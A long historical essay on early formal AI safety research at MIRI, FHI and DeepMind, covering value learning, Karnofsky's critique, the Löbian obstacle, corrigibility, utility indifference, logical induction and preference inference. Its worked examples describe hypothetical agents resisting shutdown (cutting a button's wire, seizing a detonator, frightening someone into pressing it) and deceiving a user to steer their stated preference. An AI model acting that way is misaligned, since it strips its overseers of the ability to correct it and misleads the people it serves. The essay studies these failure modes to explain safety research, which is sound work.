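$P_1$ is the agent's prediction of how things will go if it takes action $a$. $P_2$ is the probability that $U$ is the correct utility function, given everything that happens in $h$, including things the agent has not seen yet.

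That last detail gives the agent a reason to learn. Suppose a household machine assigns probability 0.6 to its owner wanting coffee and 0.4 to his wanting tea. Coffee is quick, so it is worth 1 if he wants it. Tea is worth 0.8 if he wants it, and the wrong drink is worth nothing. Asking first loses 0.1 to delay, but in the histories where he answers, $P_2$ moves nearly all its weight to the right candidate. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.6 for making coffee at once, so the machine asks.

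The agent could also tell him that the tea is stale and then ask. If $P_2$ treats the resulting "coffee" as truthful, this is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, more than asking honestly. Everitt and Hutter's later condition, that an agent must not expect its own actions to shift its beliefs in a predictable direction, would rule this out, because a coaxed answer should leave the probability of coffee at 0.6. Dewey's formula takes $P_1$ and $P_2$ as given, so the whole difficulty of human values becomes the difficulty of specifying $P_2$. Several years later, MIRI still listed as open questions what examples could train such a learner and how to keep it safe while it learns.

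### Karnofsky's critique

In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong in May 2012, Karnofsky explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He wrote that its work, if it had any effect, was more likely to increase the danger than to reduce it (Karnofsky, 2012).

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had built what it believed to be a Friendly AI, and that a hundred of the world's most qualified people had checked a formal argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if somebody switched it on. One reason came from a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, about cryptography, where people have proved schemes secure and later found that the proof or the formal definition of "secure" was wrong. Karnofsky added that even if the definition captured the programmers' wishes exactly, fulfilling those wishes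 might be catastrophic. He also argued that complex plans tend to fail without feedback, and that this plan allowed no experiments before the AI was switched on.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool works out the best option and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, and the user decides what to do. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Almost all existing software runs as a tool, or easily could, so he saw no reason to assume that a very intelligent program would have to pursue a goal of its own. A general-purpose tool might even help people solve the Friendliness problem, which would make earlier theory pointless. He also doubted that general AI would arrive in a single jump. If specialised programs changed the world gradually, a theory written beforehand would be like "trying to design Facebook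 before the Internet was in use".

In the rest of the post, Karnofsky criticised the organisation for having few impressive endorsements, few publications per person, and a staff who believed in their own superior rationality despite limited accomplishments. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, which had a budget of $541,080. Karnofsky's main complaint was that the institute existed to develop AI or a theory of Friendliness, but its staff seemed to spend most of their time on other things.

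Luke Muehlhauser, who joined in September 2011 and soon became executive director, read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and accepted much of it. He said its complaints were either correct or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. In the comments on the post, he described phoning the institute's advisers after his appointment. Most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote in the same thread that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation, and that it had survived on donations until it found someone who could.

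Neither Yudkowsky nor Karnofsky changed his mind about tools. Yudkowsky held that the label matters little, since a very powerful program whose mathematics is wrong goes wrong in much the same way whether its designer called it a tool or an agent. A system administrator in the thread made what seems to me the more practical point, that when one of his scripts answers a question reliably, he lets it act on the answer to save himself work. This suggests that a tool is hard to keep as a tool once it becomes useful, but it doesn't refute Karnofsky. He had said himself that people racing for power might choose agents, and he thought the remedy was security measures, not a theory of Friendliness.

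### A conference sold, a name changed

The institute had founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, in 2006. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a separate organisation in California, announced that it had bought the event. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) called the sale part of the biggest shift in its operations since the Summit began. Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, which now had enough supporters that qualified researchers were available to hire. Most of the proceeds from the sale went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the institute's rationality training.

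The same newsletter reported that Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Barasz had spent a week in November working on one problem at the Berkeley office, and that they thought the outcome was worth between one and three papers. The institute also named four new research associates: Herreshoff, who had a mathematics degree from Stanford; Barasz, who worked at Google; Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student in Vienna; and Hibbard, even though Yudkowsky had used his proposal as a cautionary example.

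When staff visited IDSIA, Hutter's former institute in Lugano, on 14 December, the announcement sent there still described the Singularity Institute as a networking centre for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors, with an annual conference of about a thousand people.

Singularity University had made a name change part of the deal, to avoid confusion between the two organizations, and in January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that the new name reflected its move towards technical research. A later mission statement, quoted in EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, includes developing "formal tools" for the design and analysis of general-purpose AI, but omits the founders' earlier plan to build the machine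 themselves.

Karnofsky's influence on this change is hard to judge. Concentrating on research almost exactly answered his complaint about the gap between the institute's aims and its activities. But Muehlhauser had begun reforming the institute before May 2012, and he described the move to research as something it had wanted for about a decade.

### Why mathematics?

The leaders gave several reasons, and not all gave the same ones. In its strategy for that year, MIRI (2013) wrote that few people could do good strategic research on AI risk, that Bostrom's group was already doing some, and that MIRI had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI because of Yudkowsky. Mathematics also got academics' attention sooner. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser reported with some excitement that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had commented on the draft of MIRI's first mathematical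 result within hours.

That result came from the November workshop, and Christiano went on developing it. It concerns a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive consistent language can define its own truth. Participants found that a system can nevertheless describe its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect. There is an assignment under which, whenever a sentence's probability lies strictly between $a$ and $b$, the assignment gives probability 1 to the statement that it lies in that range.

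Yudkowsky gave a blunter reason than Muehlhauser. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, which MIRI released in January 2014, he told Karnofsky that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that his plan was to "just go do it". He had little hope of handing theorems to an unrelated project about to build AGI, because its builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. Muehlhauser favoured technical work partly because he expected to learn some things about the strategic situation only by trying to design safe systems. He also thought that technical problems attracted abler people, who would then think about strategy too. He guessed that the fastest route to AGI was a large patchwork of machine learning and narrow programs, which is very different from the architecture MIRI was studying.

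Two people in the room pressed on this gap. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, and thought that with enough technical work one could add safety late in the process. Dario Amodei, who later led one of the two agendas of 2016, asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system inside a Friendly AI if Google had trained it with neural networks and nobody understood it in detail. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy with it, so long as the module only supplied beliefs about the world and made no decisions. He worried about any component that chose actions, especially actions that changed the system itself, because one mistake there could permanently change its goals. He also distrusted testing as a safeguard, because a thousand successful trials are good evidence about the next one only if it resembles them, and a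 machine that has just become far more capable is in new circumstances.

MIRI later argued more carefully for pure theory. It distinguished checking that a system meets its specification, which existing engineering already does, from working out what the specification of a safe general agent would be, which had no journals, supervisors or agreed problems. MIRI chose the second because fewer people were working on it. It also conceded that a formal proof about an AGI is only strong probabilistic evidence, since the proof's assumptions may be false, which was Dai's point about cryptography. The remaining disagreement was over whether a partial theory is worth having before anyone can experiment.

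### The Löbian obstacle

A question from the 2011 interview came to define the programme: when would an agent that acts only on proofs agree to build, or turn into, another agent of the same kind? Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. "Tiling" refers to a repeating pattern in which each agent approves a successor much like itself.

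The agent's proof system, $T$, must be strong enough to do arithmetic, and $\Box\varphi$ means that $T$ proves $\varphi$. The agent takes an action $b$ only if it can prove in $T$ that $b$ achieves its goal $G$. Suppose the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same $T$.

1. Before building, the agent must prove that whatever the successor does will achieve $G$.
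2. It knows the successor's rule, so it can prove that if the successor does $b$, then $\Box(b \to G)$.
3. To get from there to $G$ it needs to know that a thing $T$ proves is actually so, which is the principle $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$.
4. It can't check the successor's proof, because the successor has not found it yet. It needs the principle in advance, for every statement the successor might prove.

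Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this demand cannot be met. His theorem says that if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. The proof uses a self-referring sentence $\psi$, which says roughly "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". Suppose $T$ proves $\psi$. Then $T$ also proves $\Box\psi$, and from these two it proves $\varphi$. This argument can be formalized in $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$. If $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then it proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$. This is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$, hence $\Box\psi$, and hence $\varphi$.

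This holds for any $\varphi$, so a system that asserts its own soundness for every statement proves every statement, including 0 = 1. An agent using such a system could "prove" that any action achieves its goal. A consistent agent of this kind cannot approve an exact copy of itself on general grounds, and it has the same trouble trusting its future self.

The easy way around this problem is to give the successor a weaker logical system. A stronger system $T_1$ can prove that everything $T_0$ proves is true, so an agent using $T_1$ can safely build one that uses $T_0$. But each descendant is then logically weaker than its parent, even though the machine was supposed to improve itself, and an agent that starts with a hundred such levels can have only a hundred generations of descendants.

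Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented two ways for each system in a line of successors to trust the next. Herreshoff's uses an infinite descending sequence of systems, each able to prove the next one sound. Fallenstein's uses a single system throughout and adds a symbol, $\kappa$, for some unspecified whole number. When the successor proves a statement about $\kappa$, its parent accepts the statement only for $\kappa - 1$. Each generation loses one step, but because the value of $\kappa$ is never fixed, every generation can use the same rule. Both constructions avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote that they had only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. Their results covered deterministic environments, with a crude extension to probabilities. They had no satisfactory rule for a self-modifying agent that is uncertain about its world, as any real one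 would be.

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose its goal is for someone to press a button at some point. If the agent can prove that its successor will make sure this happens, it has no need to press the button now. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares discussed this "procrastination paradox" alongside the Löbian obstacle in 2014.

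Löb's theorem also helped MIRI with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. A group that included Barasz and Patrick LaVictoire studied programs that can read one another's code, and considered one that cooperates only if it can prove its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate" is itself a theorem. By Löb's theorem, it follows that both cooperate. They can do so even if their code differs in other respects, unlike simpler programs that cooperate only with exact copies. In MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, Muehlhauser counted this as a philosophical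 idea successfully turned into mathematics. He described the tiling paper and de Blanc's as toy versions meant to give insight, without claiming to solve the problem.

### The shutdown button

A tiling agent that works perfectly preserves its goals, including any mistakes in them. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky with Armstrong of FHI, sets out requirements for an agent that will let its makers correct it. They reduced the problem to a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when its programmers press the button, but it should not try to stop them from pressing it or get them to press it. It should also make sure that any program it writes or turns into behaves the same way. Otherwise, it should do its normal work.

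The obvious design gives the agent one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down, and switches between them when someone presses a button. Suppose the agent gets 10 units of utility from normal work and 2 from shutting down. A press would lower its utility by 8, so it has a reason to cut the button's wire. If the designers raise the value of shutting down to 20, a press would raise its utility by 10, so it has a reason to press the button itself or frighten someone into pressing it. Setting both values to 10 removes these incentives until circumstances change the value of normal work.

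Armstrong had proposed a self-adjusting correction that makes the agent expect to do equally well whether or not the button is pressed. This removes its motive to cause or prevent a press, but it also removes any reason to repair a broken button, or to build the same willingness to shut down into a new program if leaving it out is slightly easier. Soares and colleagues examined variations and reported that none met all of their requirements. Their paper leaves the problem open, and its lasting contribution was probably to state exactly what a solution would have to do and to show that the simplest attempts fail.

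### Betting on theorems

Ordinary probability theory assumes that its users have already worked out every logical consequence of what they know. No machine has done this, and a machine may need to estimate the probability that a program will halt, or that a distant digit of π is 7, long before it can compute the answer. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor, gives a method for assigning such probabilities and proves that the method has many desirable properties.

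Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which each mathematical statement has a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The share's price on a given day is the probability the system assigns to the statement. A slow, reliable process proves more statements every day. The traders are all the programs that can work out their trades in a time that grows no faster than some power of the number of days. A logical inductor is a system whose prices no such trader can exploit by making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They proved that a computable algorithm can do this by finding prices each day at which the traders, taken together, have nothing to gain.

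This requirement makes prices converge to a consistent set of probabilities. If a quick program can list a series of true theorems, the inductor learns to price them near a dollar as they come up, even if their proofs would take vastly longer to find. If no quick program can find a pattern in the distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. It also assigns a probability approaching 1 to the claim that its own axioms won't produce a contradiction in any given number of steps. The slow process eventually settles each claim of this kind, so a trader could make money from an inductor that stayed unsure of them. The inductor never becomes certain that its axioms are consistent, and Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. High confidence still loosens the Löbian obstacle, because an agent that accepts it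 in place of proof can have reasonable trust in its own later judgement.

The guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, and the algorithm is computable but wildly impractical. Timelines Wiki calls the paper a major breakthrough, and its theorem is certainly the most substantial of the programme. But the theorem is about belief and doesn't cover what an agent should do with its probabilities, which was the part of the tiling problem that mattered for safety.

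### MIRI after 2016

Nate Soares succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015. Answering questions online as So8res, he said the biggest change would probably be more contact with the academic mainstream. *MIRI's Approach*, an essay from that summer, defends doing research far removed from working systems, on the grounds that people can often solve a problem in principle before they can solve it in practice. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited power would play perfect chess, which clarified what practical programs were approximating. Nobody could describe a safe general agent, even assuming unlimited computing power, so MIRI tried to do that first. In 2016, a grant-maker's outside reviewers were unconvinced by some of the resulting papers.

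MIRI then began to pursue other research alongside this programme. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update (2017)* reports that MIRI had been interested in pursuing several research programmes at once since 2015. The new work was closer to engineering, and MIRI kept its content private. In 2018 it adopted a policy of not publishing most research by default. Soares explained that year that the theory had aimed at what he called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. By that measure, a toy model can succeed without ever becoming part of a machine. Such success is hard for an outsider to check, which was one of Karnofsky's complaints in 2012.

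At the end of 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on its private research and said it was reconsidering its strategy. In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, and in 2023 he publicly called for a halt to advanced AI development. Malo Bourgon became chief executive that year. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update (2024)* put policy and public communication ahead of research because MIRI thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed before someone built a dangerous system. A reader asked how confident MIRI could be that a foundational research organisation would influence policy. In 2024 MIRI set up a technical governance team, and the remaining agent foundations researchers left to continue their work elsewhere.

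MIRI's leaders still thought the questions important but had concluded that there was no time to answer them. Karnofsky had instead predicted that the theory would prove irrelevant, and so far it has had little practical use. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, who between them had written on both the Löbian obstacle and the shutdown button, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international ban on building superintelligent machines.

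## What did Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute add?

When MIRI chose mathematics in 2013, one reason it gave was that Bostrom's group at Oxford, FHI, already worked on the strategic questions about AI. FHI's work did consist mostly of arguments. Before 2016 it produced a few mathematical papers on AI safety, and Stuart Armstrong wrote or co-wrote most of them.

### Philosophers and a few others

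FHI began in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and the technology entrepreneur James Martin funded its first three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) recounts that the director at first had three salaried researchers, and that much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risks, those that could wipe out humanity or ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014).

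| Person | Post | Work on AI, 2010–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Founder and director | Arguments about the goals of intelligent machines; *Superintelligence* |
| Anders Sandberg | Researcher from 2006 | Question-answering AI; copying brains into software |
| Stuart Armstrong | Technical AI safety researcher, hired 2011 | Utility indifference, value learning, low-impact AI |
| Daniel Dewey | Technical AI safety researcher, hired 2012 | Had published his value-learning paper before he came |
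| Vincent Müller | Professor who came through an Oxford programme on future technology | Conferences on AI; a survey of experts' forecasts, with Bostrom |
| Owain Evans | Researcher at Oxford by 2015, with a doctorate from MIT's department of linguistics and philosophy | Learning people's preferences from their choices |

The list of key papers that the Future of Humanity Institute left on its website gives a rough idea of how much of its work was formal. Four of the eight papers under AI safety date from before 2017, and one of those four proves theorems. Armstrong wrote it in 2016 with Laurent Orseau, who had moved to DeepMind. The other three are an analysis of question-answering machines, a paper by Bostrom on motivation and the survey of experts. The AI governance section includes a mathematical model of rival teams racing to build AI, but it is about the developers. The list omits Armstrong's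 report on utility indifference, which later formal work used most directly.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) is the best example of the institute's non-mathematical work, and it defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same intermediate things, such as their own survival. Omohundro had argued something similar in 2008. The formulas that Hutter's group used already assume the first thesis, because they allow any utility function. Bostrom's paper gives a reason to think that the thesis might also hold for real machines, which no theorem about the formulas could supply.

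### Paying the agent back for the button

FHI's most useful piece of mathematics is Armstrong's five-page *Utility indifference* (2010), published the year before he took up his safety post. Armstrong imagined someone holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted an AI that did not care whether the explosives went off. It might still turn on its makers, but it would have no reason to deal with the detonator first.

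Giving destruction the same utility as a successful betrayal would achieve this, but the designers would have to know what utility the AI assigns to betrayal, and if they knew that, they would make it very low instead. Armstrong's method doesn't require them to understand the AI's goals, although they must be able to alter its utility function.

Let $X$ be the event that triggers the explosives, with $X = 1$ if it happens and $X = 0$ if it does not. Group together all the possible worlds that have the same history up to that moment, and call one such group $E$. It splits into $E_1$, the worlds where the trigger goes off, and $E_0$, the worlds where it doesn't. Write $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ for the average utility in each part, weighted by probability. The new utility function $v$ equals the old one, $u$, except in the worlds where the trigger goes off:

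$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0) \quad \text{if } X = 1.$$

Averaging $v$ over $E_1$ gives $U(E_1) - U(E_1) + U(E_0) = U(E_0)$, so $E_1$ and $E_0$ are now worth the same.

In the shutdown button example, normal work is worth 10 units to the agent and shutting down is worth 2, so the correction adds 8 to every world where the button is pressed. Without the correction, the agent expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 units if the chance of a press is 10%, and 2.8 if it is 90%, so it would give up as much as 6.4 units to lower the chance from 90% to 10%. With the correction, it expects 10 units either way and has no motive to make a press more or less likely.

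The agent also recalculates the correction for each history. If a better plan raises the no-press figure to 12, the correction rises to 10 and the agent expects 12. The agent therefore always expects what it would if nobody were going to press the button, and it plans exactly as if it were sure of that. This explains why, as Soares and colleagues found in 2015, an indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken button. If mending a frayed wire would take 0.1 units of effort, mending it leaves 9.9 and ignoring it leaves 10. The agent would also strip the copper from an intact wire if the copper were worth 0.1 to its other work.

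Armstrong's proof also fits a random event better than a human decision. He recommended making $X$ something like a quantum measurement, because its probability stays fixed. If the agent could work out in advance that $X = 0$ was impossible, the correction would need the average utility of worlds that cannot occur, which means dividing zero by zero. Someone watching an AI presses the button for a reason, perhaps something the AI has not seen. An agent that plans as if nobody will press the button also plans as if that reason did not exist.

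Armstrong also saw that people could hardly sort all possible worlds into the right groups, and he thought it potentially dangerous to leave the sorting to the AI. He proved that a coarse sorting still works. An agent that cannot yet tell two groups apart can correct them together and separate them later, without making its earlier calculations wrong. The same result lets anyone with a rough, readable version of the AI's utility function check whether the two averages agree.

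The second difficulty is that an AI might rewrite itself. Applying the correction twice has the same effect as applying it once, and Armstrong expected an indifferent AI to replace its utility function only with another indifferent one, but he could not prove it. For example, another agent might threaten to destroy any AI that carried the correction, or the AI might raise the value of betrayal in worlds where the trigger never comes into play.

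In 2015 Armstrong also used indifference in *Motivated Value Selection*, his paper on agents that interfere with the learning of their own values. If an agent is compensated for whatever it loses when its values change, it has no reason to steer its teachers.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein 2017, though the paper is dated 2015) looked for a general definition of "low impact", so that a powerful AI without good values would leave most of the world as it was, even if its goal was crude or dangerous. Low impact is broader than indifference, which covers one chosen event, because it would have to cover everything the designers forgot to mention. Armstrong listed both FHI and MIRI as his affiliations on the paper.

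### A machine that only answers questions

The 2010 report cited a forthcoming paper on Oracle AI, Armstrong and his colleagues' term for a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published it as *Thinking inside the box* (2012) in *Minds and Machines*, a peer-reviewed journal that had printed Bostrom's paper on motivation a few weeks before. The journal accepted *Thinking inside the box* in the same month that Karnofsky published his case for "tool" AI.

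Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom started from the view that human intelligence is probably not the upper limit. A system far above it would have great power to shape the future according to goals that might be flawed, and making those goals safe in general had proved harder than people expected. Limiting what the system can do seemed easier, so they examined various methods of control and criticised each. They concluded that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

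Karnofsky's tool AI had no goal that depended on people following its advice. "Thinking Inside the Box," the Oxford paper, allowed for an oracle with goals of its own, which could affect the world through people who acted on its answers. The paper contains no theorem that settles how much this matters. It also leaves open a problem that containment cannot solve, because even a perfectly boxed oracle would not stop somebody else from building an unboxed machine unless its answers helped with that.

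### Learning what people want from their mistakes

Dewey's value learner had left open how to turn evidence into probabilities over utility functions, and Evans worked on a small part of that problem. His doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, was about using people's choices to learn what they want. At Oxford he continued this work with two researchers at Stanford.

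The usual method of inferring preferences from behavior assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An algorithm that treats the cigarettes as good choices, or as random slips, may predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. The paper's model therefore includes systematic mistakes like the smoker's.

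One mistake is inconsistency over time. Evans and colleagues divide the value of anything $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures impatience. If $k = 1$ and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

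In their main example, someone walks across a grid to find a meal, and the shortest way to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the café is worth 12, a doughnut is worth 6, and $k = 1$. The shop is three steps away, the café is two steps beyond it, and a detour that avoids the shop reaches the café in six steps.

| Option | Value from the start | Value at the shop door |
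|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 6/4 = 1.5 | 6 |
| Café, past the shop | 12/6 = 2 | 12/3 = 4 |
| Café, by the detour | 12/7 ≈ 1.7 | Not available |

Alice sets off for the café by the short route because, at the start, that option has the highest value, 2. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café 4, so she stops for the doughnut. Evans and colleagues call her Naive because she assumed her later self would value the options as she did at the start. Beth has the same tastes but is Sophisticated, meaning that she predicts she would give in. She knows the short route would end in a doughnut, which is worth 1.5 to her at the start, so she takes the detour.

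The algorithm has to run this reasoning backwards. It considers many possible people, each with their own tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness, and asks how likely each was to take the observed path:

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is one possible person, $a$ is the sequence of moves and $P(\theta)$ is the probability of $\theta$ before any moves are observed. Choices are noisy, so a better option is only more likely to be chosen. Suppose the algorithm is given Alice's path, along with the facts that a doughnut is worth 6 to her and that she is Naive with $k = 1$. The café must be worth more than 9, or she would not have headed for it, and less than 18, or she would not have stopped for a doughnut. A model without temptation can only explain her odd route as noise.

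Beth might also take the detour because of a mistaken belief. If the detour passes a closed noodle shop, she may be avoiding temptation, or she may want noodles and not know the shop is closed. The algorithm keeps both possibilities. In another test, given data in which someone chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, it assigned a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model that did not allow for inconsistent choices concluded that the person preferred doughnuts.

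The walkers were imaginary and had no true tastes to check against, so Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judgement. They showed 120 people the two paths, after earlier episodes in which the walker seemed to like the café, and asked them to rate explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation got the highest rating for Alice's path, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth's. This supports the claim that people interpret each other's behaviour in roughly this way, at least for choices about lunch. It cannot show that the interpretation is right, and a probability of 0.59 is not much above even odds. The method also recognises only the kinds of mistake its programmers included, so it will treat any other kind as noise or, worse, as a preference.

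On its page about Evans, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that funded the work, describes a larger project that would test such algorithms on real data and ask whether an AI could learn all human values this way. The 2015 paper did not go that far, but it implemented the value-learning idea in a working program and tested it with an experiment that could have produced evidence against it, which few of the period's formal papers did.

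### What the university gave and what it cost

FHI staff had no teaching duties, and Bostrom tried to shield them from the rest of academic life. By the early 2010s they had a central room lined with whiteboards. The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that one researcher there was briefly overjoyed because he mistakenly thought he had solved AI safety. Sandberg says this protection let people work on subjects before they were respectable, and that short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual people. FHI extended perhaps 30% of those contracts.

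FHI gave its staff less protection from academic and funding pressure in its early years. Sandberg writes that they felt they had to produce papers other academics would recognise, and sometimes did less relevant research to pay the bills. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on appointment panels, which affected whom it could hire, and senior appointments of people whose home discipline was not philosophy were nearly impossible. That probably helps explain why an institute so concerned with AI had so few people who could prove theorems about it, though Bostrom's own interests must be part of the reason.

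Most of the open conflict came later. Before the pandemic, FHI grew to about 40 people, more than the faculty that housed it. Staff invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophers valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

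From 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Former staff who spoke to Ough believed the faculty meant to stifle the institute. Other insiders put some of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that it constantly suffered for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021, telling Bostrom in a letter that he delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg, who warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased, concedes that FHI neglected university politics. Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute survived in the same faculty. It was also young and studied large questions, but had a more conventional academic style. Ough's magazine received money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor, but he reports the criticisms of FHI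 in detail.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him it did not consider him a racist. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew FHI's remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The university gave no specific reason in its public statement. According to Bostrom, it said that the email had played no part in the decision to close FHI, and that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

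## What part did DeepMind play before 2017?

DeepMind published almost no formal AI safety work before 2016, and the paper that changed this had a co-author at FHI. However, one of the company's three founders had written his doctorate on AIXI under Hutter and had publicly ranked AI as the century's top danger. The company also reportedly made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google.

### Legg's opinions

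Shane Legg defended his thesis, *Machine super intelligence*, in June 2008. Most of its aims concern learning theory, such as when universal agents come to behave optimally and what limits computable approximations of them. He also set out to explore "some of the big picture implications of super intelligent machines" and to ask whether the topic deserved more study. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, quotes his view that superintelligent AI would be "something approaching absolute power".

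In 2011, Legg answered written questions from a blogger who was surveying AI experts by email. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked about the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said he doubted anybody had a good estimate. He expected the people who understood such a machine to scale it well past human level before it began to improve itself.

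Legg was much less sure that theory could help yet. The blogger asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build it. Legg saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", because researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work. He thought some theoretical problems were worth working on in advance, but expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. Yudkowsky held nearly the opposite view, that the builders had to work with safety in mind from the start. One reader of the interview suggested a middle course, in which researchers would study a family of designs, verify that it was safe, and only then explore within it. Researchers would still have to know which family to study, which was the difficulty Legg had raised.

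Legg also thought the main obstacle was cultural and that more money alone would not remove it. He expected serious study of the risks to stay "fringe" until researchers believed human-level AI would arrive within their own lifetimes, and he feared an arms race if companies and governments then began to panic in secret. In an online argument, he said he wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", because it would probably be the one that mattered. These were one founder's opinions, not company policy. When the blogger wrote to him again after the Google sale, Legg replied that DeepMind was not doing any media.

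### From the Singularity Summit to Google

DeepMind made its first public appearance in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference. According to the journalist Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Demis Hassabis, a former video game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, gave a talk there entitled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", with the company's name on his opening slide. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly to meet Peter Thiel, who funded the conference and then invested in the company. Hassabis officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010 with Legg, whom he had met at University College London, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend since his school days.

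In the talk, Hassabis rejected two established routes to AGI: writing the rules of thought by hand and copying the brain's networks in detail. He wanted to borrow the brain's general methods instead, such as learning by replaying past experience. This approach owed little to AIXI, and Hodson's account of the talk does not mention safety.

The company then concentrated on reinforcement learning and trained its programs on games. In 2011 Legg had said that human-level AI would be within about five years once a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding from one to another. DeepMind soon had a program that taught itself the Atari game Breakout and learned to bounce the ball around behind the wall. Transferring what it had learned was harder. Hodson reports that the program would have failed if somebody had moved the paddle slightly higher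 on the screen.

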